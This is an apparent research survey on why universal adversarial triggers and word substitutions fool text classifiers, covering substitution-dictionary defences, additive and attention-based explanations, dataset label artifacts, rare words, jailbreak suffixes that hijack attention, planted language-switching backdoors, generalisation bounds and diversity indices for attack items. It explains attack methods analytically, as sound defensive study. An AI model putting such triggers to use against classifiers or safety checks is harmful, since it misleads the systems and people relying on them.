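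*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a better result on a less demanding test, in which people judged the sentiment of 100 texts before and after a synonym replacement. Their judgment stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and for 71% of the versions that the researchers had altered to make them vulnerable to such a replacement. Sentiment often stays the same when meaning changes, so the findings don't contradict each other.

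### A dictionary of harmful substitutions

If attackers keep using the same substitutions, a defender can list and undo them. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) built a dictionary of substitutions for film reviews and used it for attack and defence. They took 200 frequent words, found 100 reviews containing each, and attacked every review repeatedly with a version of TextFooler, which replaces words with their neighbours in an embedding space. They recorded every substitution that helped change a review's label. One was brilliant → brainy, which Yuan and colleagues had found five years earlier using a different attack.

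The score for each substitution combines four measures: the drop in the classifier's confidence, an estimate of the new word's own contribution, the frequency of success and the change in meaning. The frequency is the number of times $w \to w'$ flipped a label, divided by the number of times the attack replaced $w$ with any word. Unlike reusability, it also depends on how often the attack tried $w'$. Suppose the attack replaces "good" 1,000 times. If it tries "fabulous" 100 times and succeeds 60 times, the frequency is 6%. If it tries "wonderful" 500 times and succeeds 100 times, the frequency is 10%, even though "fabulous" succeeded in 60% of its trials and "wonderful" in only 20%.

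Attacks using the dictionary succeeded on 99.7% of reviews with an average of 27 queries, compared with 39 for the earlier method that needed the fewest. A dictionary collected on a similar model succeeded on 99.3% with 30 queries. Five English teachers labelled 100 altered texts and on average assigned the original sentiment to 95.6 of them, but they described the texts as "clunky" and "unnatural".

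The defence treats every incoming review as a possible attack. It first corrects spelling, then reverts any words that the dictionary lists as harmful replacements. If a word has several possible originals, the defence creates several versions of the review and takes a majority vote among their labels and the label of the review as received. In a tie, it chooses the opposite of the original prediction, on the assumption that many possible reversions are a sign of tampering. Reverting words in an ordinary review could cause errors, but the reverse of a harmful substitution was rarely harmful. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 91.9%, the highest of the five defences tested.

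Enhos and colleagues measured performance under attack with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Their defence scored 97.4 against TextFooler, 95.4 against TextBugger and 92.4 against BertAttack, better than the other four defences in each case. Against PWWS it scored 88.4, slightly below the best rival's 88.8. The TextFooler result is partly due to the dictionary, which came from TextFooler. The score of 99.4 against their own attack is even less informative, since the attack and the defence use the same list.

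The dictionary defence detected only 22.1% of the replaced words, compared with 68.9% for a method that looks for rare words. When it changed a word back, it recovered the exact original 78.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the rare-word method. Together, these rates imply that the dictionary restored about 17% of all replaced words exactly and the rare-word method about 29%. The dictionary still protected the labels better against all four attacks, which suggests that undoing a few influential substitutions is often enough to protect the label.

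The defence would have nothing to revert if an attacker avoided the listed substitutions, and the matrices of Xu and colleagues suggest that there are many other words to try. A dictionary collected on one model may also give less protection to another, because Enhos and colleagues found that the most effective replacements for the same word differed between BERT and two older types of network.

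## Why the same words succeed across texts

One word or phrase can fool a model on texts that have little else in common. The simplest explanation is that the model gives the word about the same weight wherever it appears. Researchers have traced large weights to patterns in the training data, to embeddings that many models share, and to the rarity of some words. Other work suggests that certain triggers affect the model so strongly that the rest of the text has little influence. Statistics can explain a narrower point, why a trigger that an attacker finds on a sample of texts also works on new ones.

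### Fixed contributions to the score

Suppose a classifier gives each word a fixed number and adds these numbers up. If $w(t)$ is what word $t$ contributes to the margin and $c$ is a constant, then

$$m(x) = c + \sum_i w(t_i)$$

If an attacker adds a word that contributes $-a$, the margin of every text falls by $a$, so the word flips exactly those texts whose margin was below $a$.

Suppose ten texts with the same label have margins of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7, 3.5 and 5.0. A word with $a = 2.5$ flips the seven texts with margins below 2.5. A weaker word with $a = 1.0$ flips only three of those seven. Adding both words lowers each margin by 3.5, which also flips the text with a margin of 2.7. This fits the finding that longer triggers tend to work better.

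A word's reusability then depends only on its strength and on how many texts have small margins. A stronger word flips every text that a weaker one does, so an attacker who tries a list of words one at a time flips no more texts than by using the strongest word alone. For example, twenty words that each flip 10% of texts would all flip the same 10%, whereas together they would flip 88% if they succeeded independently.

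The nesting holds only among texts with the same label, because with two labels, a word that lowers the margin of positive reviews raises the margin of negative ones.

Replacing a word also removes the old word's contribution. If that contribution was $b$, the replacement flips the text when

$$m(x) < a + b$$

With $a = 1.0$, an insertion fails to flip a text with a margin of 1.4, but replacing a word that contributed 0.6 flips it. An insertion flips a text with a margin of 0.9, but replacing a word that contributed −0.3 does not.

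An attacker who can replace any word will choose the one with the largest $b$. That choice doesn't depend on the new word, so the flipped sets are still nested, but in the order of $m - b$ instead of $m$. Even a neutral word, with $a = 0$, flips every text whose label depends on a single word, which is consistent with the flip rates of ordinary words in Xu and colleagues' matrices. If the attacker can use only synonyms, different new words replace different old words, so the flipped sets may no longer be nested.

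### Averages in place of sums

Most current language models are transformers, which can't add up fixed contributions in this way. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves this from the way attention works. Attention takes a weighted average of information from the tokens in a text, with weights that sum to 1. So the average for "perfect perfect perfect" is the same as for "perfect", while an additive score would triple the word's contribution.

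The proof leaves out the word-order information that real transformers receive, so Leemann and colleagues tested real models by training several on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. As they repeated the word "perfect" more times, the models' outputs stayed almost constant.

They propose a different approximation, called SLALOM, in which each token has two numbers. Its value $v$ is the score it would produce alone, and its importance $s$ determines how much it counts next to other tokens. For a classifier with two labels, the log odds $F$, which equal the difference between the two scores, are

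$$F(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When the researchers removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method.

SLALOM also gives a condition for a successful insertion. Write $S(x)$ for the sum of $e^{s}$ over the tokens of the original text. Adding a token with value $v^*$ and importance $s^*$ changes the log odds to

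$$F_{\text{new}} = \frac{S(x)\,F(x) + e^{s^*} v^*}{S(x) + e^{s^*}}$$

If $F(x)$ is positive and $v^*$ is negative, the label changes when

$$S(x)\,F(x) < e^{s^*}\,|v^*|$$

The flipped sets are still nested, because the left-hand side depends only on the text and the right-hand side only on the added token. However, a text's resistance is now its margin multiplied by $S(x)$, which grows with length. Suppose every ordinary token has $e^s = 1$, and the added token has $e^{s^*} = 4$ and $v^* = -3$. The added token flips a 20-token text with log odds of 0.5, because $20 \times 0.5 = 10$ is less than $4 \times 3 = 12$. It doesn't flip a 40-token text with the same log odds, because $40 \times 0.5 = 20$ is more than 12.

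Averaging alone therefore doesn't undermine the additive explanation of reuse. More seriously, both models ignore that a word's effect depends on its neighbours and its position. Wallace and colleagues shuffled the tokens around the planted answer in their triggers for question-answering models. The success rate of the trigger for "why" questions fell from 31.6% to an average of 1.7% over ten shuffles, while that of the trigger for "where" questions fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%. Fixed contributions describe the "where" trigger reasonably well, but the "why" trigger depends on the order of its words.

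### Words associated with a label

The additive model doesn't explain why a word has a large effect. A word can have a large effect because it appeared mostly with one label in the training data, so the classifier learned to treat it as evidence for that label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found many such words in SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset on which Wallace and colleagues tested one-word triggers. SNLI's creators showed crowdworkers a photo caption as the premise and asked for three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The workers took shortcuts, using general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" for true hypotheses. For possibly true ones they often added a purpose, and for false ones they used negation or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost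 any activity. "Cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis labelled 67.0% of SNLI pairs correctly, although the label depends on the premise too. Always choosing the most common label would be right for 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied texts, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets. More capable models seem to use the same clues in the hypothesis. ESIM, which sees both sentences, was right on 92.6% of the SNLI pairs that the simple classifier got right and on 71.3% of the rest.

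To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

PMI is zero if the word and the label are unrelated and rises as they occur together more often than chance would predict. Wallace and colleagues ranked every hypothesis word in SNLI by its PMI with each label and checked where their triggers ranked. All ten triggers that pushed the models towards "contradiction" were above the 97th percentile for that label, and "nobody" ranked highest of all. The match was weaker for triggers aimed at "entailment". Five of those ten were above the 95th percentile, but "conspicuous" was only at the 22nd.

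They then chose triggers by taking words with high PMI from the training data, instead of searching for them on the model. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" to the hypothesis reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to between 1.5% and 3.8%. This is better evidence than the rankings because it shows that an association in the data is enough to produce a trigger.

### Why contradictions resist

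One-word triggers had much less effect on pairs whose correct label was contradiction. Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is because models tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. Training on SNLI encourages this tendency, since Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of its entailment pairs, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger can't increase the overlap across the dataset, because the words that would do so differ from pair to pair.

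This explains why triggers rarely produce "entailment", but a contradiction could still become "neutral". On one model, "joyously" changed 29% of contradiction pairs to "neutral" and only 0.03% to "entailment", while "championship" changed 98% of entailment pairs to "neutral". Contradiction pairs may be harder to change because a word suggesting neutrality leaves the contradiction in place. If the premise says that a man is running and the hypothesis says that he is asleep, adding "joyously" doesn't reconcile them. In additive terms, the margin on these pairs may be larger, which fits the later success of an eight-word trigger.

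### Weak associations in common words

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should also worry about associations between words and labels that are too weak to create a universal trigger. It starts from the principle that no single word should reveal the label in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" may be common in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences.

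Their model of biased data collection assumes that people discard some examples that don't fit their expectations. Suppose there are two equally likely labels, and people throw out a share $r$ of the negative examples that contain "amazing", then draw replacements. The share of positive labels among the remaining examples with that word is

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

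If $r$ is one half, two thirds of these examples are positive. Collecting more examples in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

To detect it, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share $\hat{p}$ of a word's occurrences that have a given label with the share $p_0$ expected by chance:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of occurrences, and $p_0$ is one third because SNLI has three labels. A word that appears 30 times, 60% of them in contradictions, has a $z$ of 3.1. One that appears 30,000 times, 36% of them in contradictions, has a $z$ of 9.8. PMI would rank the rare word far higher, although the evidence of bias is stronger for the common one. The words with the highest $z$ for "neutral" in SNLI were "for" and "to".

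Gardner and colleagues gave a model single words as input and compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ for each label with the 50 lowest. The high-$z$ words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was 2.2 points. Words may have different effects in full sentences, but the results suggest that ordinary words can also shift the score slightly, which would be enough to flip texts with very small margins.

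Other datasets have similar patterns. In a collection of arguments, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) found that a model could exploit the word "not" when choosing between two possible assumptions. The word appeared in only one of the two options in 64% of cases, and choosing that option was right 61% of the time. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (2021) found that the five strongest clues were single words in most of the ten datasets it examined. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that balancing each word across the labels wouldn't remove every shortcut, because combinations of words can also reveal the label.

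### Triggers without a label association

A word associated with a label may also change the correct answer. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a search for triggers that make a fact-checking model reject claims that the evidence supports. Of the 18 best triggers across all directions of attack, eight were negation words such as "nothing" and "nobody". The first of them cut the model's F1 score to 0.014, but these words also reversed the meaning of the claim, so the model's new answer was often correct. Requiring triggers to preserve the claim's meaning made them harder to find and less effective. The same problem applies to "nobody" on SNLI but much less to "tv", which doesn't negate anything.

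This explanation fits triggers for question answering less well. Wallace and colleagues calculated the PMI between each type of question and the words near its answers. "Because" had the highest PMI for "why" questions, but other tokens in the triggers never appeared near answers of the relevant type in the data. The researchers also built 20 triggers from randomly chosen high-PMI words, and the best was only slightly more effective than adding the planted answer alone.

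The models' tendency to match answers to question types explains more of the triggers' success. Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The triggers then succeeded on all "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 96% of "why" questions. The trigger contained a phrase that resembled a date, a person or a place, and the model chose it because it fit the question type. Like an association between a single word and a label, this tendency applies across texts.

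Some classifiers also have effective triggers that don't rely on label associations. Li, Liu and colleagues tested the five words with the strongest label associations on three small film-review classifiers in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*. The words flipped the predictions for 10% to 20% of texts on an LSTM and 10% to 50% on a convolutional network (CNN). They flipped none on a network with one layer of self-attention, the mechanism that transformers use. But optimised three-word triggers fooled self-attention classifiers on 16% to 100% of texts, depending on the classifier's embeddings.

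Li and colleagues conclude that self-attention protects models from these shortcuts. Their comparison is limited because it tests single words against three-word triggers and uses a very small network. Gardner and colleagues found clear effects of single words in RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are much larger self-attention models. Li and colleagues' result still shows that removing label associations from the training data might not remove every universal trigger.

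### Embeddings shared between models

Many classifiers start with embeddings that someone else has trained on a large body of text. A weakness in these embeddings could pass to every model that uses them.

Li and colleagues tested this by combining their three network designs with three sets of pretrained embeddings, which they kept fixed during training. GloVe and FastText give each word the same vector in every text, while BERT's vector for a word depends on the surrounding words. The researchers searched for triggers on an LSTM with each kind of embedding, then tried those triggers on the other networks.

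The table shows the results for the self-attention network. Each figure is the success rate of the transferred trigger as a percentage of the success rate of triggers made for the target itself, so it can exceed 100.

| Dataset | Embeddings of the source model | Target with FastText | Target with GloVe | Target with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business reviews (Yelp) | FastText | 42 | 5 | 0 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | GloVe | 0 | 73 | 0 |
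| Business reviews (Yelp) | BERT | 2 | 15 | 70 |
| Film reviews | FastText | 93 | 100 | 12 |
| Film reviews | GloVe | 82 | 100 | 12 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 5 | 1 | 156 |

On the Yelp reviews, triggers transferred well only between models with the same embeddings, but on the film reviews they also transferred well between models using FastText and GloVe. These embeddings come from different training methods, so the triggers must exploit something the models share besides identical vectors. All the film-review classifiers, including the BERT-based ones, were trained on the same reviews and could have learned the same label associations, but this alone wouldn't explain why triggers hardly transferred between the BERT-based classifiers and the others.

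These experiments mainly explain transfer across models and are only indirect evidence about transfer across inputs. GloVe and FastText give an added word the same vector in every text, which makes a consistent effect more likely, whereas the vector from BERT changes with the context. This could be why triggers made directly for the BERT-based classifiers were usually less successful. On the Yelp reviews, the ordinary trigger search succeeded on 97% of texts against the self-attention network with GloVe, 98% with FastText and only 10% with BERT. The rate was 15% without pretrained embeddings, so pretrained embeddings can make a model either more or less vulnerable.

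Yuan and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where network design affected transfer more than the embeddings did. Li and colleagues point out that those experiments used alterations tailored to individual texts, whereas their own used universal triggers. A universal trigger may rely more on the embeddings because, unlike a tailored alteration, it can't depend on how a particular network combines the words of one text.

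### Rare words

Successful replacements are often rare words. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier's prediction switched from positive to negative. A model has seen few examples of a rare word, so its response to the word could be badly calibrated. If a word appears in only three training texts and the two labels are equally common, there is a one-in-four chance that all three texts have the same label. The model may then learn a strong but false association between the word and that label.

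Mozes and colleagues measured how often the original words and their replacements occurred in the training data. For all four attacks and both film-review datasets, the replacements were rarer on average, even after excluding words that never appeared in training. But the rarest replacements came from an attack that chose words and synonyms at random. The table compares the attacks on a RoBERTa classifier for long film reviews, which was 93.4% accurate before the attacks. The middle column is calculated from the average logarithms of the word frequencies.

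| Attack | Typical rarity of the new word compared with the old | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 67 times rarer | 87.3 |
| Random words, most harmful synonym | 55 times rarer | 41.5 |
| Genetic search | 16 times rarer | 47.7 |
| PWWS | 12 times rarer | 41.0 |

The random attack used rarer words than the effective attacks but was by far the weakest, which suggests that rarity did not cause the errors. A simpler explanation for the rare words in all the attacks is that most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself.

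Mozes and colleagues also limited the attacks to replacements as common as the original words. The attacks became much less effective, which seems to support rarity as a cause of their success. But the limit also left fewer replacements to choose from, so the test can't separate the two effects. A fair comparison would give each attack equally long lists of common and rare synonyms.

The same study used the difference in frequency to build a defence, which replaces rare words in an incoming text with more common words of similar meaning and flags the text if the classifier's confidence drops sharply. Against PWWS on the long reviews, the defence detected 76.4% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9.3% of ordinary texts. Changing the words back raised accuracy under attack from 41.0% to 75.4%. Rarity is therefore a useful sign of tampering, but it may not have caused the errors, since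 restoring the original words would undo an attack whatever made it work.

None of these tests measured how often one rare word works across texts. Rarity and label association are also hard to separate, because a word that appears thousands of times rarely has an extreme share of one label. For example, "nobody" has one of the strongest links to contradiction in SNLI but appears in very few hypotheses.

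### Triggers that drown out the text

A trigger might also work by reducing the influence of the original text. In SLALOM, a token with very high importance takes nearly all the weight in the average, so the output approaches that token's value whatever else the text contains. Such a trigger would succeed even on texts with large margins.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that the suffixes that work on the most requests also tend to dominate the model's attention most strongly.

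Some tokens have a similar effect without any attacker optimising them. *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that turn a whole sentence into one vector to compare meanings. Repeatedly adding certain "sticky tokens" to a sentence pulls its similarity to any other sentence towards a fixed value. In one version of the model Sentence-T5, adding copies of the Romanian word "lucrarea" moved similarities towards about 0.8, while adding "and" had a much smaller effect.

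Chen and colleagues found 868 sticky tokens in 40 models. Many were special markers, unused vocabulary entries or fragments of words from other languages, which fits the idea that models handle poorly trained tokens badly. But ordinary words such as "human", "carpet" and "hello" were also sticky in some models, so rarity can't be the whole reason. The tokens also took up a disproportionate share of the models' attention and more than halved some models' accuracy on one document-search task.

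To produce the attacker's chosen answer, a trigger must dominate the text and also contain content that favours that answer. Sticky tokens make all sentences look about equally similar, which erases information without favouring a particular label. In SLALOM's terms, a token with high importance does little harm if its value is close to zero.

That content may act through parts of the model that already do the relevant job. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined backdoors, triggers planted in a model during training, that made the model switch languages. The researchers identified the attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) that responded to the trigger and those that responded to ordinary text in the language. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either group, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across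 models and languages, so the triggers used some of the same heads as ordinary text but also others. This supports the explanation only by analogy, because a planted trigger may differ from one that an attacker finds in an unaltered model.

### From a sample to new texts

An attacker tests triggers on a sample of texts. A standard statistical argument shows that if the triggers are short and the sample is large, the search is unlikely to find one that works on the sample by luck and fails on other texts, even with trillions of possible triggers.

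Start with a single trigger that the attacker chose before seeing the sample. Let $r$ be its true success rate and $\hat{r}$ its success rate on $n$ independently drawn texts. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample makes the trigger look much better than it is:

$$\Pr[\hat{r} - r \geq \varepsilon] \leq e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 1,000 texts and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.04.

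The attacker actually chooses the best of many triggers, so the guarantee has to cover all of them at once. The chance that at least one of $N$ triggers looks too good is no more than the sum of their separate chances, $N e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is called the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a permitted failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

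With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are $30{,}000^3$, or 27 trillion, possible three-token triggers. For 1,000 texts and 95% confidence, the error is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{3\ln 30{,}000 + \ln 20}{2 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 0.13$$

A three-token trigger that succeeds on 80% of the sample therefore succeeds on at least 67% of texts from the same source. Choosing from 27 trillion triggers makes the error only about three times as large as testing a single trigger, because the error depends on the logarithm of $N$. For six-token triggers, the error is 0.18.

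*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same bound to prompts, the short texts that tell an image classifier what each class is. It also uses a refined bound, which replaces $\ln N$ with a term that is smaller for phrases to which a language model assigns higher probability. For one set of prompts on CIFAR-10, the basic bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 12.8% and the refined bound at most 6.3%. The measured rate was 2.8%. The refined bound would also be tighter for natural-sounding triggers. For an eight-token trigger and 1,000 texts, the error is 0.21 with the basic bound and 0.15 with the refined bound if the language model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 50.

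The bound explains generalisation, but not why a strong trigger exists. It also holds for a model on which no three-token trigger flips more than 5% of texts, in which case the search would be unlikely to find one that flipped more than 18% of the sample. Akinwande and colleagues make the same point about prompts, since their bounds depend on the image model already containing useful features. When they scrambled some of the training labels, accuracy fell on both training and test images, because short prompts are too limited to memorise random labels. Likewise, a short trigger can't fool a model on a thousand texts unless the model responds to it similarly on many of them.

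The bound covers only new texts from the same source, so it doesn't apply to Liu and colleagues' finding that a suffix found on scientific papers also worked on news and patents. It is also uninformative for very small samples. For a five-token suffix and ten texts, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.65, but a success rate can't be wrong by more than 1. Even so, Liu and colleagues' suffixes, each from a search on only ten documents, flipped 43% of unseen documents.

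Li and colleagues searched for triggers using only one text. They made slightly altered copies of its embeddings and averaged the gradients over these copies. In most cases, the resulting triggers were more than half as successful as triggers from an ordinary search over many texts. On the film reviews, 76% of the tokens in the two kinds of trigger were the same.

A single text can't provide a statistical guarantee, so this success must depend on how the model works. Additive scoring may explain it, because if a word has the same effect in every text, testing more texts adds little information. However, the method had clear failures. On one CNN trained on Yelp reviews, the ordinary search found a trigger that fooled the network on every text, while both versions of the single-text search found none that worked.

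## Diversity indices for successful attack items

A diversity index is a single number that measures how varied the successful attack items (trigger phrases, replacement words or replacement names) are. Ecologists developed most of these indices to describe how the animals in an area divide into species, and the formulas apply to attacks if each success counts as an animal and each distinct item as a species. In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied one to the drug and disease names that fooled language models, and took a low value as a sign of a universal attack.

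### The chance of drawing the same item twice

Suppose item $i$ accounts for $n_i$ of the $N$ successes, so its share is $p_i = n_i/N$. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, measured the concentration of a population by summing the squared shares:

$$\lambda = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Simpson's index $\lambda$ is the chance that two members drawn at random belong to the same group. It equals 1 if everyone is in one group and $1/Z$ if $Z$ groups are equally common. The Gini–Simpson index, $1 - \lambda$, is the chance that the two members belong to different groups.

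If each of 100 successes used a different item, then $\lambda = 100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$ and the index is 0.99. If five items produced 20 successes each, then $\lambda = 5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.2$ and the index is 0.80. If one item produced 60 successes and 40 others produced one each, then $\lambda = 0.6^2 + 40 \times 0.01^2 = 0.364$ and the index is 0.636.

The varied collection contains no repeats, yet its index is slightly below 1. The formula assumes draws with replacement, so the same success can come up twice, with probability $1/N$. This matters more for short lists. Ten successes with ten different items score only 0.90. Simpson avoided the problem by counting pairs of distinct members:

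$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The corrected index, $1 - \hat{\lambda}$, is 1 for the varied collection, 0.808 for the five-item collection and 0.642 for the lopsided one. On average, the uncorrected index is $(N-1)/N$ times the true value, so it is 10% too low with ten successes and 1% too low with 100. The correction is therefore most useful for comparing attacks with very different numbers of successes. Yule had published a nearly identical measure in 1944 for studying the vocabulary of literary works. That use is similar to this one because many attack items are words.

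### Effective numbers

The other common index is Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain one would be about the item behind a randomly chosen success:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With logarithms to base 2, Shannon entropy is roughly the number of yes/no questions needed to identify an item. It is 6.6 for the varied collection, 2.3 for the five-item collection and 3.1 for the lopsided one.

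Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that neither index is itself a diversity, just as a sphere's radius indicates its volume without being its volume. Most people would call a community of sixteen equally common species twice as diverse as a community of eight, but its entropy is 4 bits compared with 3. Jost's solution is to ask how many equally common species would give the same value of the index. For example, $D$ equally common species have a Gini–Simpson index of $1 - 1/D$. Setting this equal to the observed index $x$ and solving for $D$ gives

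$$D = \frac{1}{1-x}$$

This is the effective number. Hill had published a general formula in 1973, which covers a whole family of effective numbers:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order $q$ determines how much weight common items get. At order 0, every item that appears at least once counts equally, so $D_0$ is the number of different items. The formula is undefined at order 1, but as $q$ approaches 1 it approaches $e^H$, which weights each item in proportion to its share. Order 2 gives $1/\lambda$, which depends mainly on the most common items.

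| | 100 items, once each | 5 items, 20 times each | 1 item 60 times, 40 items once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.636 |
| Corrected index | 1.00 | 0.808 | 0.642 |
| Shannon entropy (natural logarithm) | 4.61 | 1.61 | 2.15 |
| Effective number, order 0 | 100 | 5 | 41 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 100 | 5 | 8.6 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 100 | 5 | 2.7 |

Only five items produced all 100 successes, but an index of 0.80 looks diverse on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale is very compressed near the top. An index of 0.90 corresponds to ten equally common items, 0.95 to twenty and 0.99 to a hundred. Researchers who want to know whether a few items produced most of the successes should therefore report the effective number, which readers can interpret without knowing the formula.

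An effective number also needs to be reported with its order, because the order can change which of two collections is more diverse. The lopsided collection has an effective number of 41 at order 0, 8.6 at order 1 and 2.7 at order 2, while the five-item collection has 5 at all three. The ranking changes at an order of about 1.3. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, recommend plotting the effective number against the order to show such reversals. These are common in real data. Among 120 pairs of sites on the Norwegian seabed, the curves crossed for at least 53.

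For attacks, order 2 is a better guide to dominance than order 0 because items that succeed only once hardly affect it. At higher orders, the effective number approaches one divided by the largest share, which is 1.7 for the lopsided collection. The largest share itself, 60%, is easier to understand.

The compression also distorts comparisons between collections. Suppose 50 equally common words fool one classifier and 50 different words, also equally common, fool another. Each collection has an index of 0.98, and the pooled collection has an index of 0.99. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.99, which suggests that the classifiers have almost the same weaknesses. The effective numbers are 50 and 100, and their ratio is 0.5, the lowest possible for two collections of equal size. Jost makes this calculation for imaginary bird communities in Costa Rica and Indonesia, then repeats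 it with real butterflies from the canopy and understorey of a rainforest. For the butterflies, the ratio of the indices is 0.95, while the ratio of the effective numbers is 0.59, much closer to the minimum.

Effective numbers from small collections are imprecise. Simpson derived the variance of $\hat{\lambda}$, which for large samples is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\lambda}) \approx \frac{4}{N}\left[\sum_i p_i^3 - \left(\sum_i p_i^2\right)^2\right]$$

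For the lopsided collection, this gives a standard error of 0.058. If the 100 successes are independent draws, a 95% confidence interval for the order-2 effective number runs from about 2.1 to 4.1. For the varied collection, $\hat{\lambda}$ is zero and the corrected effective number is infinite. The uncorrected value is 100, which is the number of successes and the highest value it can take. A list without repeats shows that the attack has many items to draw on, but it doesn't give an upper limit on their number.

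### Spelling variants and near-synonyms

All these formulas treat any two distinct items as having nothing in common. But a list of successful words might include "film", "films" and "Film", and a list of drug names might include the same drug under a brand name and a chemical name. Counting these separately raises the diversity score even if they exploit the same weakness.

The doubling property of effective numbers gives the size of the increase. If every item splits into two equally common variants, the effective number doubles at every order. If each item in the five-item collection had four spellings, used five times each, the effective number would rise from 5 to 20 and the Gini–Simpson index from 0.80 to 0.95.

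Converting everything to lower case and a standard spelling before counting solves the simplest cases. Synonyms are harder, because their similarity is a matter of degree. Rao (1980), in *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, built a measure of diversity from the dissimilarity between individuals. If $d_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity between items $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1, Rao's quadratic entropy is the average dissimilarity of two random draws:

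$$Q = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

If any two different items have a dissimilarity of 1, this is the Gini–Simpson index.

Leinster and Cobbold extended the idea to effective numbers of every order. Let $Z_{ij}$ be the similarity between items $i$ and $j$, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for identical ones. The average similarity between item $i$ and a randomly drawn item is

$$(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\, p_j$$

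An item with a high value is ordinary, in the sense that the collection contains many items like it. The effective number is

$$D_q^Z = \left(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

If different items have zero similarity, this is Hill's formula. If two items are identical, merging them changes nothing.

In the earlier example of five items with four spellings each, each spelling has a share of 0.05. If two spellings of the same item have a similarity of 0.9, each spelling's average similarity to the collection is $0.05 \times (1 + 3 \times 0.9) = 0.185$. The effective number is then $1/0.185$, or 5.4, which is close to the 5 from merging the spellings and far from 20. If the 100 items of the varied collection were all variants of one phrase, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the others, the effective number would fall from 100 to 1.1, while the Gini–Simpson index would remain at 0.99.

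Taking similarity into account can also change which of two collections is more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold show this with counts of six butterfly species, again from a rainforest's canopy and understorey. When similarity is ignored, the order-2 effective numbers are 3.7 for the canopy and 3.2 for the understorey. If species of the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, the numbers become 2.4 and 2.8, because most of the canopy butterflies belong to one genus. The researchers admit that 0.5 was an arbitrary choice, but they argue that ignoring similarity is also a choice, and a less realistic one, since it sets every similarity between different species to zero.

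Different definitions of similarity can give very different diversity scores for the same attack items. Spelling similarity doesn't group synonyms together. Embedding similarity does, but it can also group words with opposite meanings. The five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet would count as about five items by their pixel values, but almost as one by their appearance. A researcher could instead call two words similar if they flip the same texts. That definition is the most relevant to reuse, but it requires trying both words on every text, and those results are enough to calculate reusability directly.

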